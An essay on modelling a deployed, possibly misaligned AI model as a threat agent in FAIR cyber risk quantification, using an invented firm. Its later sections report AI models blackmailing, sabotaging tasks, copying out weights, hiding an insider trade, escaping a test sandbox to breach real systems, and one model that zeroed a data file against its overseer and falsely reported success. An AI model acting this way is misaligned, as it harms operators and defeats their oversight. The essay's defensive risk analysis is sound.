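# Treating a misaligned AI model as the attacker in quantitative cyber risk models

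## How cyber risk models break a loss into factors

Cyber risk quantification estimates how much money an organisation stands to lose over a given period, usually a year, from attacks on its computer systems and from failures of those systems. Managers use the estimate for decisions such as whether to buy insurance, which security projects to fund first, or whether a proposed defence is worth its price. Records alone are seldom enough to produce the estimate, because the worst incidents are rare and many organisations never measure what an incident cost them. Analysts therefore split the loss into factors, estimate each factor separately and combine the results.

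One common way to break a loss into factors is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method Jack Jones created. Wang, Neil and Fenton count it among the most popular methods of its kind in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*. The Open Group, an industry consortium that writes technology standards, published a version of it as *Risk Taxonomy* (2009). The current version, Open FAIR, consists of two Open Group documents from November 2021. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the factors, and *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* sets out how to estimate and combine them. The FAIR Institute, a separate body whose standards committee Jones chairs, maintains a parallel text, *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025).

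The attackers in a FAIR analysis are usually people, such as criminals, hostile governments or disgruntled staff, but an attacker could also be an AI model that the organisation itself has deployed. A misaligned model is one whose goals, and therefore actions, differ from what its developers or deployers intended. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe one way this could happen, in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick its human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. They call this deceptive alignment. In a worked example, they rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low.

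Ratings of that kind can put a scenario on a list of concerns, but they give a finance director no basis for choosing between guarding against it and, say, replacing an old firewall. Estimates in money allow that comparison, which is partly why Touzet and colleagues argue for numbers. They also point out that a model's score on a capability test is only an input to a risk estimate, since it leaves out how the harm would come about. They warn that people tend to give figures more weight than their accuracy deserves. This warning is quite relevant to a misaligned AI, because loss records for such an attacker barely exist.

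Open FAIR defines a threat agent as anything that can act against an asset in a way that causes harm, so an AI model can qualify. The FAIR Institute lists technological threat agents alongside human, animal and natural ones. The Open Group also mentions artificially intelligent threat agents, but its example is malicious programs, which it describes as extensions of the people who created them. A misaligned model is different because its creators did not intend the harm.

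### From contact to loss

Open FAIR defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst first writes down a single loss scenario that states who or what acts, against which asset, by what route, and with what observable result. The risk that an employee with administrator rights deletes the customer database is specific enough to estimate, while "the risk of being hacked" is too vague. The attackers in a scenario form a threat community, a group of threat agents, such as privileged insiders, that share key characteristics.

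The frequency side follows the order of events. A threat agent must first come into contact with the asset, which the FAIR Institute takes to mean being in a position to act against it. Contact may be random, intentional or regular. Someone who stumbles on an unprotected server makes random contact, while a cleaning crew that passes the same desk every evening has regular contact with any cash left on it. Most contacts don't lead to action. The probability of action is the chance that a threat agent in contact with an asset acts against it. This probability is practically one for a tornado, but for a thinking attacker it depends on the expected gain, the effort and the danger of being caught.

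When the agent does act, a threat event has taken place, whether or not any harm results. The Open Group gives the example of a hacker who attacks a web server and fails. Malice is not necessary either: a technician who trips over a power cord in a data centre has caused a threat event, and it turns into a loss event only if the plug comes out. Vulnerability is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. In averages, the chain reads:

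- threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action
- loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability
- expected yearly loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Each frequency is multiplied by a probability, which cannot exceed one, so there are never more attempts than contacts or more losses than attempts. The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent.

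Loss magnitude is the probable cost of one successful attack. Analysts estimate it by adding up six kinds of cost: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation. Some of these fall on the organisation directly, while others occur only if customers, regulators or the press react, so they have their own probability.

### Capability against resistance

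FAIR uses "vulnerability" to mean a probability, whereas in everyday security talk the word means a flaw in software. The mismatch has caused enough trouble that the FAIR Institute now says "susceptibility" instead. Tucker's *FAIR Standards Update* presents the change as part of clearing up the different names in use.

There are two ways to arrive at the number. An organisation with good logs can divide successful attacks by attempted ones. Without logs, the analyst compares the attacker's strength with that of the defences:

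vulnerability = P(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat capability is the force an attacker can apply through skill, time and resources. This force has no natural unit, so FAIR expresses it as a percentile of attackers. An attacker at the 90th percentile is more capable than 90 per cent of attackers. Resistance strength, which The Open Group called control strength in 2009, is the highest percentile of attackers that the defences can withstand. A password policy with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile should withstand cracking attempts by the least capable 80 per cent of attackers, but not by the rest.

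The numbers for an attacker's capability and a defence's resistance each apply to only one kind of attack. The Open Group compares resistance to the tensile strength of a rope, which matters if someone hangs a weight on the rope but not if someone sets fire to it. Antivirus software does little against an employee committing fraud, and a network engineer who is highly skilled at technical attacks may be very bad at false accounting.

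A percentile also ranks attackers without showing how far apart they are, and it means nothing until the analyst has chosen the population in which they are ranked. The FAIR Institute concedes that both measures are abstract rather than empirical. In its example, a defence with a resistance between 70 and 90 per cent should repel every attacker below 70 and fail against every attacker above 90. Between those values the outcome is uncertain, so the analyst has to compare probabilities.

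### An invented firm

The following example uses an invented company and invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The company runs an online service and employs 200 engineers with access to production, the live systems its customers depend on. The loss scenario is sabotage, in which an engineer deliberately damages those systems.

Engineers across the firm attempt sabotage 0.02 times a year, or once every fifty years. The capability of an engineer who tries it is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 40th to the 90th percentile. The resistance of the firm's defences, which include code review, access limits and backups, is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 60th to the 80th percentile.

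An attempt always fails in the two-fifths of the capability range below 60 and always succeeds in the one-fifth above 80. The remaining two-fifths covers the same range as the defences, so capability is higher half the time. Vulnerability is therefore 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4, meaning that two attempts in five succeed.

If there are 0.02 attempts a year and each has a 0.4 probability of causing a loss, the expected frequency is 0.008 losses a year, or one every 125 years on average. If each loss costs $5 million, the expected loss is $40,000 a year.

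The estimate of 0.02 attempts a year can be broken down further. If each engineer works on production once a day for 250 working days, the firm has 50,000 contacts a year, so the probability of action is four in ten million per contact.

| Factor | Unit | Value for the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Contacts a year | 50,000 |
| Probability of action | Probability | 0.0000004 |
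| Threat event frequency | Attempts a year | 0.02 |
| Threat capability | Percentile of attackers | 40th to 90th |
| Resistance strength | Percentile of attackers | 60th to 80th |
| Vulnerability | Probability | 0.4 |
| Loss event frequency | Losses a year | 0.008 |
| Loss magnitude | Dollars per loss | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | Dollars a year | $40,000 |

### Ranges and simulation

Analysts cannot know that sabotage happens exactly 0.02 times a year, so The Open Group asks for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. People without practice tend to make their ranges too narrow. The writer Douglas Hubbard suggests testing a range with an imaginary bet. The analyst can either win $1,000 if the true value falls within the range or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. An analyst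 who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it. A range can also be too wide to be useful. Nobody learns much, for example, from hearing that a Boeing 787's wings span somewhere from 1 to 1,000 feet.

The analyst also chooses a distribution, which sets how likely the values between the two ends are. A uniform distribution, like the two used for the invented firm, suits an analyst who knows only the ends. A log-normal one suits costs that are mostly modest but occasionally enormous. Wang and colleagues criticise FAIR for allowing only triangular distributions, which handle such extremes badly. This criticism applies more to the spreadsheet tool they examined than to the standards, because The Open Group and the FAIR Institute both let the analyst choose the distribution.

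Ranges cannot simply be multiplied like single numbers. Multiplying all the worst cases together, for instance, gives a figure far less likely than any one of them. The usual answer is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the coming year many thousands of times with inputs drawn at random. For a FAIR analysis it runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw a threat event frequency from its range.
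2. Find the vulnerability by drawing a capability and a resistance at random, noting which is higher, and repeating. The share of draws in which capability wins is the vulnerability.
3. Multiply the two to get an average number of losses a year. Then draw a whole number of losses for this particular simulated year from a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often independent events occur around a known average.
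4. Draw a separate cost for each of those losses. Where outsiders may react, draw whether they do, and add what the reaction costs.
5. Add up the costs, record the total, and start on the next simulated year.

Suppose the invented firm runs 100,000 simulated years with its inputs fixed at the values above. About 99,200 of those years have no loss. About 800 contain a $5 million loss, and perhaps three of those contain two. The average annual loss is still $40,000, although no single year has a loss of that amount.

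An insurer takes on that spread. The Open Group's *Open FAIR Risk Analysis Process Guide* says that buyers take out insurance to transfer the variation in cost, while still paying a premium close to the average cost. A careless summary can hide the spread entirely. Analysts often report the annual loss that would be exceeded in one year out of ten, but for this firm that figure is zero, as is the figure for one year out of a hundred.

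Rare losses also require long simulations. A run of only 1,000 years would produce eight losses on average but could easily produce three or thirteen, so the estimated average annual loss could be anywhere from $15,000 to $65,000. Wang and colleagues used a million samples for the benchmark they compared other methods with. More samples reduce this sampling error, but if the figure of 0.02 attempts is wrong, the estimate will still be wrong however many years are simulated.

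### Where to start estimating

The Open Group advises analysts to estimate at the highest level for which they have good data, rather than fill in every factor. They should go down a level only when that makes the answer more useful. Lower levels are more abstract, and each adds its own error. An organisation that has suffered the same kind of loss several times in recent years, with no great change in its defences, can estimate loss event frequency directly from its records, without estimating any percentiles.

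One example in the standard is estimating how many plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone who knows his work well might say 20 to 40. Someone who knows only a little about Elizabethan playwrights could reason that a career lasted 10 to 30 years and produced one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90. Splitting the question lets the second person give an answer, though with a much wider range.

The invented firm has no past sabotage to count, so it must go down one level and estimate attempts and vulnerability. It should not go further down, to contacts, because it would then have to estimate the chance that a contact leads to an attempt. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of four in ten million from one of eight in ten million, yet the second would double the expected loss. Even the number of attempts is hard to estimate from the firm's own experience. Ten years without an attempt would rule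 out only rates above about 0.3 a year at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that is fifteen times the figure in the example. The firm would have to rely on other companies' records and expert judgement.

Breaking vulnerability down into capability and resistance helps analysts compare security controls. A security control is any person, policy, process or technology that reduces the frequency or size of loss, and different controls affect different factors. A firewall reduces contact, a visible surveillance camera may lower the probability of action, a software patch raises resistance, and a backup reduces the size of a loss. If the invented firm starts requiring a second engineer to approve every change to production, and this raises its resistance from the 60th–80th percentile to the 70th–90th, vulnerability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the expected loss falls from $40,000 to $20,000.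 Judged only by average loss, the new rule is worth having if it costs less than $20,000 a year.

A low expected loss can mislead if it depends mostly on attempts being rare. The Open Group calls a risk "unstable" when it is low solely because attempts are rare and no preventive security control is in place, and gives rogue database administrators as its example. The invented firm doesn't quite fit that definition, since its defences stop three attempts in five, but most of its safety still comes from engineers hardly ever trying. If they made one attempt a year instead of one every fifty years, the same defences would leave the firm with an expected loss of $2 million a year.

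The figure of 0.02 applies to 200 people, each with their own history and reasons for behaving well. The firm now plans to give their work and their access to production to many copies of one AI model.

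## Whether a deployed model is an insider, an outsider or a faulty component

The invented firm's loss scenario named an engineer who deliberately damages production systems. Once copies of an AI model do the engineers' work, the analyst has to replace the engineer in the scenario. The model might sabotage production, an outsider might trick the model into damaging it, or the model might damage it by mistake. All three incidents could look the same, with a deleted database and a service that customers can't use. The distinction still matters because it determines which past incidents the analyst can count and which defences would have helped.

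### Where existing taxonomies put AI

*A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025), a guide for the FAIR Institute, lists ten types of threat actor. Six attack from outside (cybercriminals, nation states, hacktivists, cyber terrorists, competitors and amateurs with borrowed hacking tools), three attack from within (privileged insiders, non-privileged insiders and disgruntled employees), and the tenth type is AI agents.

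The last entry, "AI agents", is a poor fit for the invented firm's model. It describes systems that "can be used maliciously", and its examples are bots that write phishing emails, malware that adapts to avoid detection, and programs that fool facial recognition. In all of these, a person wants the attack and uses AI to carry it out. Goyal and colleagues allow that an AI agent may "operate independently within set parameters", but none of their examples is a system that the victim installed on purpose. The entry for privileged insiders matches the access that the firm's model will have, but it covers only employees and contractors. The Open Group's one example, malicious software, leaves a similar gap. An analyst who picked "AI agents" could end up estimating how often criminals use AI, which is a different risk with different records.

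Research on the security of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools, mostly treats the agent as the victim. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and described six classes of actor whose dishonesty could cause harm: the agent's developer, the operator who deploys it, its users, other agents, suppliers of components, and the environment of documents and web pages it reads. The survey also lists adversaries who are outside the system, have limited legitimate access, or tamper with the supply chain. Neither list includes the deployed agent itself, although the survey's catalogue of threats includes deceptive alignment and a slow drift in which harmful behaviour builds up without anyone having planted an instruction.

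*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by separating the cause of a harm from its intent. It classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and when they occur. Under that scheme, harms from a misaligned model and from a merely unreliable one are both caused by an AI and may differ only in intent. This suits a loss scenario better than a list of actor types, because the firm already knows the model will have access and needs to ask separately what the model might do with it.

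### The case for calling it an insider

Human insiders differ from hackers in that somebody gave them their access. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks this description now fits models too. Its memo to the US government, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), starts from the official American definition, under which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The memo reduces this to two elements, authorised access and damaging action. Intent is not required, so the definition covers both a careless clerk and an employee who leaks documents in the belief that it is right.

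Their evidence on access comes from defence. The US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues' evidence of damaging action comes mostly from experiments. In these, models have covertly reported information to third parties, resorted to blackmail, sabotaged tasks, and tried to copy out their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Models have also secretly tried to use restricted tools and lied about what they had done, which would make the other acts harder to detect. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in a controlled adversarial test may not carry over to deployment.

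One of the human cases that Pistillo and colleagues cite is close to the scenario at the invented firm. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it. Stronger perimeter security would not have stopped him, because he already had the permissions. A model with those permissions could do the same. Pistillo and colleagues therefore have good grounds for calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable", at least in the sense that the possible harms are much the same.

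The similarity doesn't extend to frequency. An experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour can show that an act is possible, but The Open Group tells analysts to select probable threat events and leave out highly improbable ones. The memo also suggests that models may now pose a higher risk than staff, because government agencies run insider programmes for people and most of the rules behind them refer to "a person" or "personnel". That argument is about weak defences and gives no reason to think that a model is more likely than a clerk to act.

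Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reach the same category from personnel security, which involves vetting staff and watching for those who turn against their employer. Martin is a former head of the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They write that human insiders differ mainly in how deliberate they are, how far an outsider directs them, how well they conceal themselves, when they turned, and how much they can reach. All five distinctions also make sense for a model.

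Most known human insiders became harmful after they joined. Martin and Mercer think a trustworthy model could also become harmful after deployment, for example because it meets new data or because well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions. An attacker could also slip new instructions into its input. A single check before the model gets access would miss these later changes.

Organisations tend to underestimate how many insiders they have, because capable insiders hide and managers take the lack of evidence as reassurance. Martin and Mercer suspect that a model could be even harder to detect, partly because its training data may have included every known insider case, but they have no measurements to support this.

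Martin and Mercer are more sceptical about intent than the Apollo memo is. They cite an experiment in which a language model, working as a stock trader, received an illicit tip, traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager. That resembles deliberate fraud, but they point out that the instructions only suggested that management disapproved of insider trading, while the model's stated goal was to make money. Most people would infer that they should obey management, but a language model may not. On their reading, apparent deceit can be a by-product of statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions.

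A risk analyst can estimate yearly losses without settling that dispute. Whatever went on inside the model, the trade was harmful and the manager got a false account of it, so the analyst needs to know how often this happens and whether the concealment works. But it matters a good deal whether a model's harmful actions adjust to the defences around it, because that determines whether past success at catching them predicts future success.

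### What carries over from personnel security

Before estimating anything, an Open FAIR analyst can write a profile of the threat community. The Open Group suggests covering characteristics such as motive, objective, access method, personal risk tolerance, desired visibility, sponsorship, skill and resources. For the firm's model, the analyst could fill in the access method from a list of permissions and could at least begin to measure skill and resources. The other entries are much harder to fill in. An engineer who sabotages production might be angry about a missed promotion or paid by a competitor. A misaligned model has no career or personal finances that could explain its behavior, and its goals are by definition not the ones its developers intended.

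An unknown motive also makes the size of the loss harder to estimate. The Open Group expects motive to drive what an attacker does with an asset, so a thief seeking money is more likely to take a laptop than destroy a critical server. If the analyst cannot specify a model's motive, the model might delete data, leak it or quietly corrupt it. Each outcome has a different cost, so the analyst would have to estimate them as separate scenarios.

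The practical measures carry over better than the psychology. Martin and Mercer divide these measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. Both kinds rest on foundations such as governance and culture.

Vetting comes first, but its checks on identity papers, criminal records, job history and debts have no direct equivalent for a model. Martin and Mercer loosely compare a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, to a CV, and the model's training data to a candidate's known associates. They also suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of models' wrongdoing, which would serve as a criminal record.

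Testing is a more promising substitute. A developer can quickly put a model through ten thousand staged temptations, which no employer could do with a job applicant. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that resemble the model's intended job and environment. But Martin and Mercer cite research in which models trained to act covertly kept their deceptive behaviour through later safety training, and some changed their behaviour on a set date. A clean result therefore shows only how the model behaves under the conditions the testers created. It also applies only to the version tested, so an upgraded model needs to be vetted again.

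Of the controls used against insiders, restricting access needs the fewest changes to apply to a model. Employees tend to collect permissions as they move between jobs because nobody cancels the old ones, a problem security staff call privilege creep. It can happen to a model too, and Martin and Mercer add that a model might persuade a manager to grant it more access by claiming that it couldn't do its work otherwise. But a firm can give a model permissions that expire at the end of each task, which would probably be impractical for an employee who does dozens of tasks a day.

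Continuous monitoring of employees also has a close counterpart for models. Employers use software that looks for unusual activity and for data leaving the network, and they give staff a confidential way to report a colleague who is behaving oddly. The software can monitor a model just as well, and may detect more, since a model does nearly all of its work on a computer. Reports from colleagues are a weaker defence if those colleagues are copies of the same model. Martin and Mercer propose having models from different vendors check each other's output, which at least avoids relying on a model to report its own copies.

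The Open Group gives detection no category of its own because monitoring reduces human insider risk in more than one way. An employee who knows about the cameras may decide not to act. An alert may let the security team step in before any damage occurs, or shorten the cleanup afterwards. The benefits of an alert do not depend on who the attacker is. Deterrence depends on the attacker fearing the consequences, so estimating how often a model would act involves judging whether it can be said to fear anything. Martin and Mercer seem doubtful, because they adapt deterrence to AI by aiming it at outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate a model.

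Of the measures used against human insiders, dismissal and arrest carry over worst to a model. When the invented firm catches an engineer attempting sabotage, it can dismiss that person, call the police and carry on with the other 199 engineers. If one copy of the model attempts sabotage, the firm has reason to distrust every copy, and withdrawing them all would stop most of its engineering work. Managers may therefore be tempted to treat the attempt as a glitch. Pistillo and colleagues want organisations to specify in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how to contain it and revoke its permissions. The firm could follow such a rule more easily if it also kept some people, or a second model, able to take over the work.

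Personnel security provides less quantitative evidence. Martin and Mercer describe it as an immature discipline whose practices often have limited evidence behind them, and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but no signs yet reliably identify an emerging insider. The invented firm could therefore borrow a checklist from this field, but not an estimate of how often insider events occur.

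### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

Companies protect themselves from their customers and from their engineers in different ways. A social network, for instance, lets millions of strangers type whatever they like and relies on its code to stop them from opening other users' private messages, without any employee having to watch. Its engineers need to change the code and repair the databases, so a fixed rule that blocked every dangerous action would also block their work. Instead, the company has a second engineer review each change and requires several people to approve the most sensitive commands.

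Those methods depend on human labour, and they work partly because engineers are few and one caught probing the defences seldom gets a second try. Both conditions could fail when a model does an engineer's work. The model may need an engineer's broad access, while its copies are as hard to watch individually as a large number of customers.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the engineers' 50,000 yearly contacts with production is a change that a colleague spends fifteen minutes reviewing. That takes 12,500 hours a year, or about eight full-time reviewers at 1,600 hours each. If the model's copies make a million changes a year, the same review takes 250,000 hours and about 156 reviewers, nearly as many people as the firm once employed to do the work itself. The firm would probably review a sample, shorten each review, or hand the reviewing to another model, and any of these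 could lower resistance strength.

One reply is that a model is a tool, and a firm doesn't have to give a tool the access it gives an employee. One copy of the model could write code in an isolated test system, where it could only propose changes. A different copy could run the tests, and a small conventional program could install whatever passed. Each copy would see only the database rows its task required. Companies already split duties this way among their staff, even though engineers would work faster with full access. The firm could also run the model on separate machines from the tools it uses, so that unexpected traffic between the two would stand out. The model would then look more like a customer than an engineer, and automatic security would become usable again.

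This reply is right that broad access is a choice, but it is less certain that firms will restrict it. Every restriction means somebody has to grant exceptions, and the savings from AI come largely from removing people from the process. Some work is also hard to do with narrow permissions. For example, an engineer tracing the cause of an outage cannot say beforehand which systems will need inspecting. The deployments that Pistillo and colleagues describe have moved towards wider access, and Martin and Mercer expect the same elsewhere, since organisations adopt AI to process far more data than people can.

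Narrow permissions reduce the number of assets a model touches directly, which lowers contact frequency, but they do less to prevent harm done through the model's legitimate output. A copy that is only allowed to propose code can still propose sabotaged code, and if the tests miss it, the conventional program will install it.

The analyst can therefore decide whether the invented firm's model is an insider or an outsider from facts about its access, without any theory of AI. These facts are the credentials that each copy will hold and the actions it can take without approval. If they match an engineer's, the analyst should estimate resistance against someone who is already inside. The analyst should not count a plan to narrow the access until the firm has carried it out.

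The attacker may also be an outsider in a plainer sense. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal could hide instructions in a bug report that the model reads, and the model might follow them. In the similar case of an employee who falls for a phishing email and unwittingly lets a criminal in, Goyal and colleagues say the analyst should name the criminal as the threat and treat the employee's mistake as part of the method. By the same reasoning, a hijacked model is part of the method, and the analyst should estimate how often criminals try to hijack it. The model's ability to ignore planted instructions then counts as part of the firm's resistance, whereas in the sabotage scenario the model's capability counted as the attacker's.

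### Harm without an adversary

Calling the model a tool suggests that it might also simply break. The Open Group recognises four types of threat event. In a malicious event, somebody intends harm, such as an attempted theft. An error is an unintended act, such as typing the wrong command. In a failure, somebody gives the right command and the system does not perform as intended. The fourth type is natural events, such as high winds.

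A misaligned model is hard to place in this list because its category depends on whose intentions count. Suppose an engineer tells the model to speed up a database and the model deletes the audit logs, apparently to save space. Judged by the engineer's intentions, this is a failure, since the command was right and the result was wrong. But if the model deleted the logs to hide something, the same event is malicious when judged by the model's intentions. The definition of a misaligned model allows both descriptions, so the developer has shipped a faulty product and the firm may also have an adversary on its network.

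Goyal and colleagues ask analysts to record whether a threat actor is malicious or accidental, because intent affects the loss. An insider who steals a design may send it to a competitor, while a design leaked by accident may never reach one. Intent also affects how well the defences work. Nobody designs accidental mistakes to get past automated tests, so if the tests catch 98 of every 100 harmful mistakes this year, they will probably catch a similar share next year, provided the work stays the same. Somebody who wants a harmful change to get through will look for the kind that the tests miss, so the 98 per cent rate is a poor guide to how many deliberate changes the same tests will catch.

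A firm can sort incidents by how harmful changes get past review, without deciding whether the model has intentions in any deeper sense. If harmful changes pass review no more often than comparable harmless mistakes, the analyst can treat them as errors. If they cluster where review is weakest, it is safer to assume an adversary. A firm would need many incidents to see such a pattern, so it could not use this method to classify a single incident, such as one deleted database.

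Some engineers would object to looking for a culprit, whether an attacker or a faulty component. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and rules. An accident happens when the system's controls don't keep it within safe limits. Safety engineers have used STAMP for decades, together with an analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to systems that contain AI.

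STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the states of the system, called hazards, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each process, by what means, and with what feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, such as an approval that should not have come or a shutdown that came too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could arise, looking at the controller, the process it directs, and the channels that carry commands and feedback between them.

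At the invented firm, the controller might be an engineer who approves the model's changes, and the process is the model's work on production. The engineer issues commands through the approval button and gets feedback from test results. Now suppose the tests run on a day-old copy of production, and the engineer doesn't know this. The model writes a change that would have been safe yesterday, the tests pass, and the engineer approves it. The change wipes out data that customers entered this morning. The model did what the engineer asked, and the engineer followed the rules. The fault was the stale feedback, which gave the engineer a wrong picture of the system.

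An analyst looking only for threat agents could easily miss this scenario. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss. They also mention passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. A firm with eight reviewers and enough work for 156 might lose oversight this way without ever deciding to abandon review.

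STPA does not replace the estimate, though, because its four steps show how a loss could come about but not how often it would happen per year or what it would cost. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, and they leave open whether it could apply to far more capable AI. Their detailed work covers a simple system with one controller and one process. They leave systems with several AI agents, which the firm plans to have, for later work.

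The two methods differ more deeply in structure. FAIR multiplies its factors on the assumption that they are independent, while analysts using STPA look for harm in the interactions between parts. Some researchers reviewed by Barrett and colleagues conclude that existing probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems with AI, and call for STPA or new forms of probabilistic assessment. A more modest approach is to use STPA first to find scenarios, then quantify those for which the firm has data. The stale test system is a good candidate because the firm can count how often its tests and live systems differ.

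### What each choice changes in the calculation

The Open Group advises analysts to separate scenarios when the threat agents differ significantly in capability, route of attack or how often they act. Sabotage by the model, hijacking by an outsider and plain error differ in all three ways, so the invented firm should analyse them separately and add up the expected losses.

| Factor | Model as insider | Outsider using the model | Model as faulty component |
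|---|---|---|---|
| Threat event | The model attempts harm | An outsider plants instructions | The model makes a harmful mistake, or the system around it fails |
| Source for the frequency | Almost no records | Logs and reports of such attacks | The firm's own incident records |
| Vulnerability | The model's capability against defences facing someone already inside | The outsider's skill against the filters and the model's ability to ignore planted instructions | The share of mistakes that get past tests and review |
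| Loss magnitude | Depends on an unknown goal | Depends on the outsider's goal | Depends on where the mistake happens to fall |

Some of these scenarios are much harder to estimate than others, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's million yearly changes contains a harmful mistake, which makes 100 threat events. Tests and review stop 98 of them, and the remaining two cost $50,000 each, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Suppose also that outsiders plant instructions five times a year, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that a success costs $1 million, which adds $50,000 a year to the expected loss. After a year or two, the firm could check several of these figures against its own logs.

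For sabotage, the firm might start from its human rate of 0.02 attempts a year among 200 engineers, and leave vulnerability at 0.4 and the cost at $5 million. It then has to decide what counts as one insider. If the whole model counts as one engineer, there are 0.0001 attempts a year and the expected loss is $200. If 2,000 copies run at a time and each counts as an engineer, the expected loss is $400,000. If the firm applies the human probability of action to each of the million changes, it is $800,000. The last estimate is 4,000 times the first, and the insider comparison gives no reason to prefer any of the three. All three also assume that a model acts against its employer at a human rate, for which there is no evidence.

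Classing the model as an insider could also distort the estimate of loss magnitude. According to The Open Group, malicious insiders have typically not caused significant regulatory or reputation losses, because people recognise that trusted staff are very hard to guard against. An analyst might assume the same for the model, but regulators and customers may be less forgiving towards a firm that chose the model, set its permissions and replaced its staff with it. Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement yet on who should answer for an AI's actions. Until there is, the firm would do better to estimate these losses separately than to reuse the low figures for human insiders.

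Separate scenarios also need separate records. When a model deletes a database, "error" is the natural label in the incident log because it requires no theory about the model's goals. If staff use that label every time, the log will show no attempted sabotage however much there was, and next year's analyst will take the zero as evidence that there was none. The firm could instead separately investigate any incident in which the model also hid what it had done, for instance by altering a log or giving a false account to the reviewer. Some of these cases would turn out to be errors, since ordinary mistakes can produce false accounts too.

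## How often a model would act against its operator

Comparing the model with human insiders gave the invented firm three estimates of its yearly loss from sabotage by the model, and the highest was 4,000 times the lowest. All three used the rate at which human engineers attempt sabotage. To replace that rate with evidence about models, the firm must estimate contact frequency and the probability of action, which together determine threat event frequency.

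For its human engineers, the firm did better to estimate attempts directly than to estimate contact and the probability of action separately. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) makes an exception where a security control would change one of the two. That exception applies to the model, because the firm can reduce contact by giving the model fewer tasks and can change the probability of action by choosing a different model.

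Contact is easy to measure, because every task puts a copy in a position to do harm and the firm can count tasks from its logs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the copies complete 3 million tasks a year, a million of which end in a change to production. The count changes little from month to month as long as the model is used for the same work. But the probability of action might be one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero, so it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty about the number of attempts.

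Removing a model's access to a system is a good defence when the model doesn't need that access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that models had misused real websites, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The invented firm can't do the same with its production systems because it wants the model to work on them.

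### What would make a model act

The probability that a human attacker will act depends on what the attacker believes about the value of the act, the effort it requires and the danger of being caught. For a model, the analyst has to infer these factors from behaviour.

The clearest evidence on value comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no sign that any of the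 models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise.

A model that would break the rules to finish its task is most likely to do so when no permitted method would work. The firm could estimate how often such tasks come up by counting those that nobody could complete within the rules.

A model may also act against its operator because it objects to the task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already objected, and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced the contents of a data file with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported that the procedure had succeeded. An analyst who ranked the firm's assets by market value would miss this kind of motive, because nothing in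 the laboratory's cache would interest a thief.

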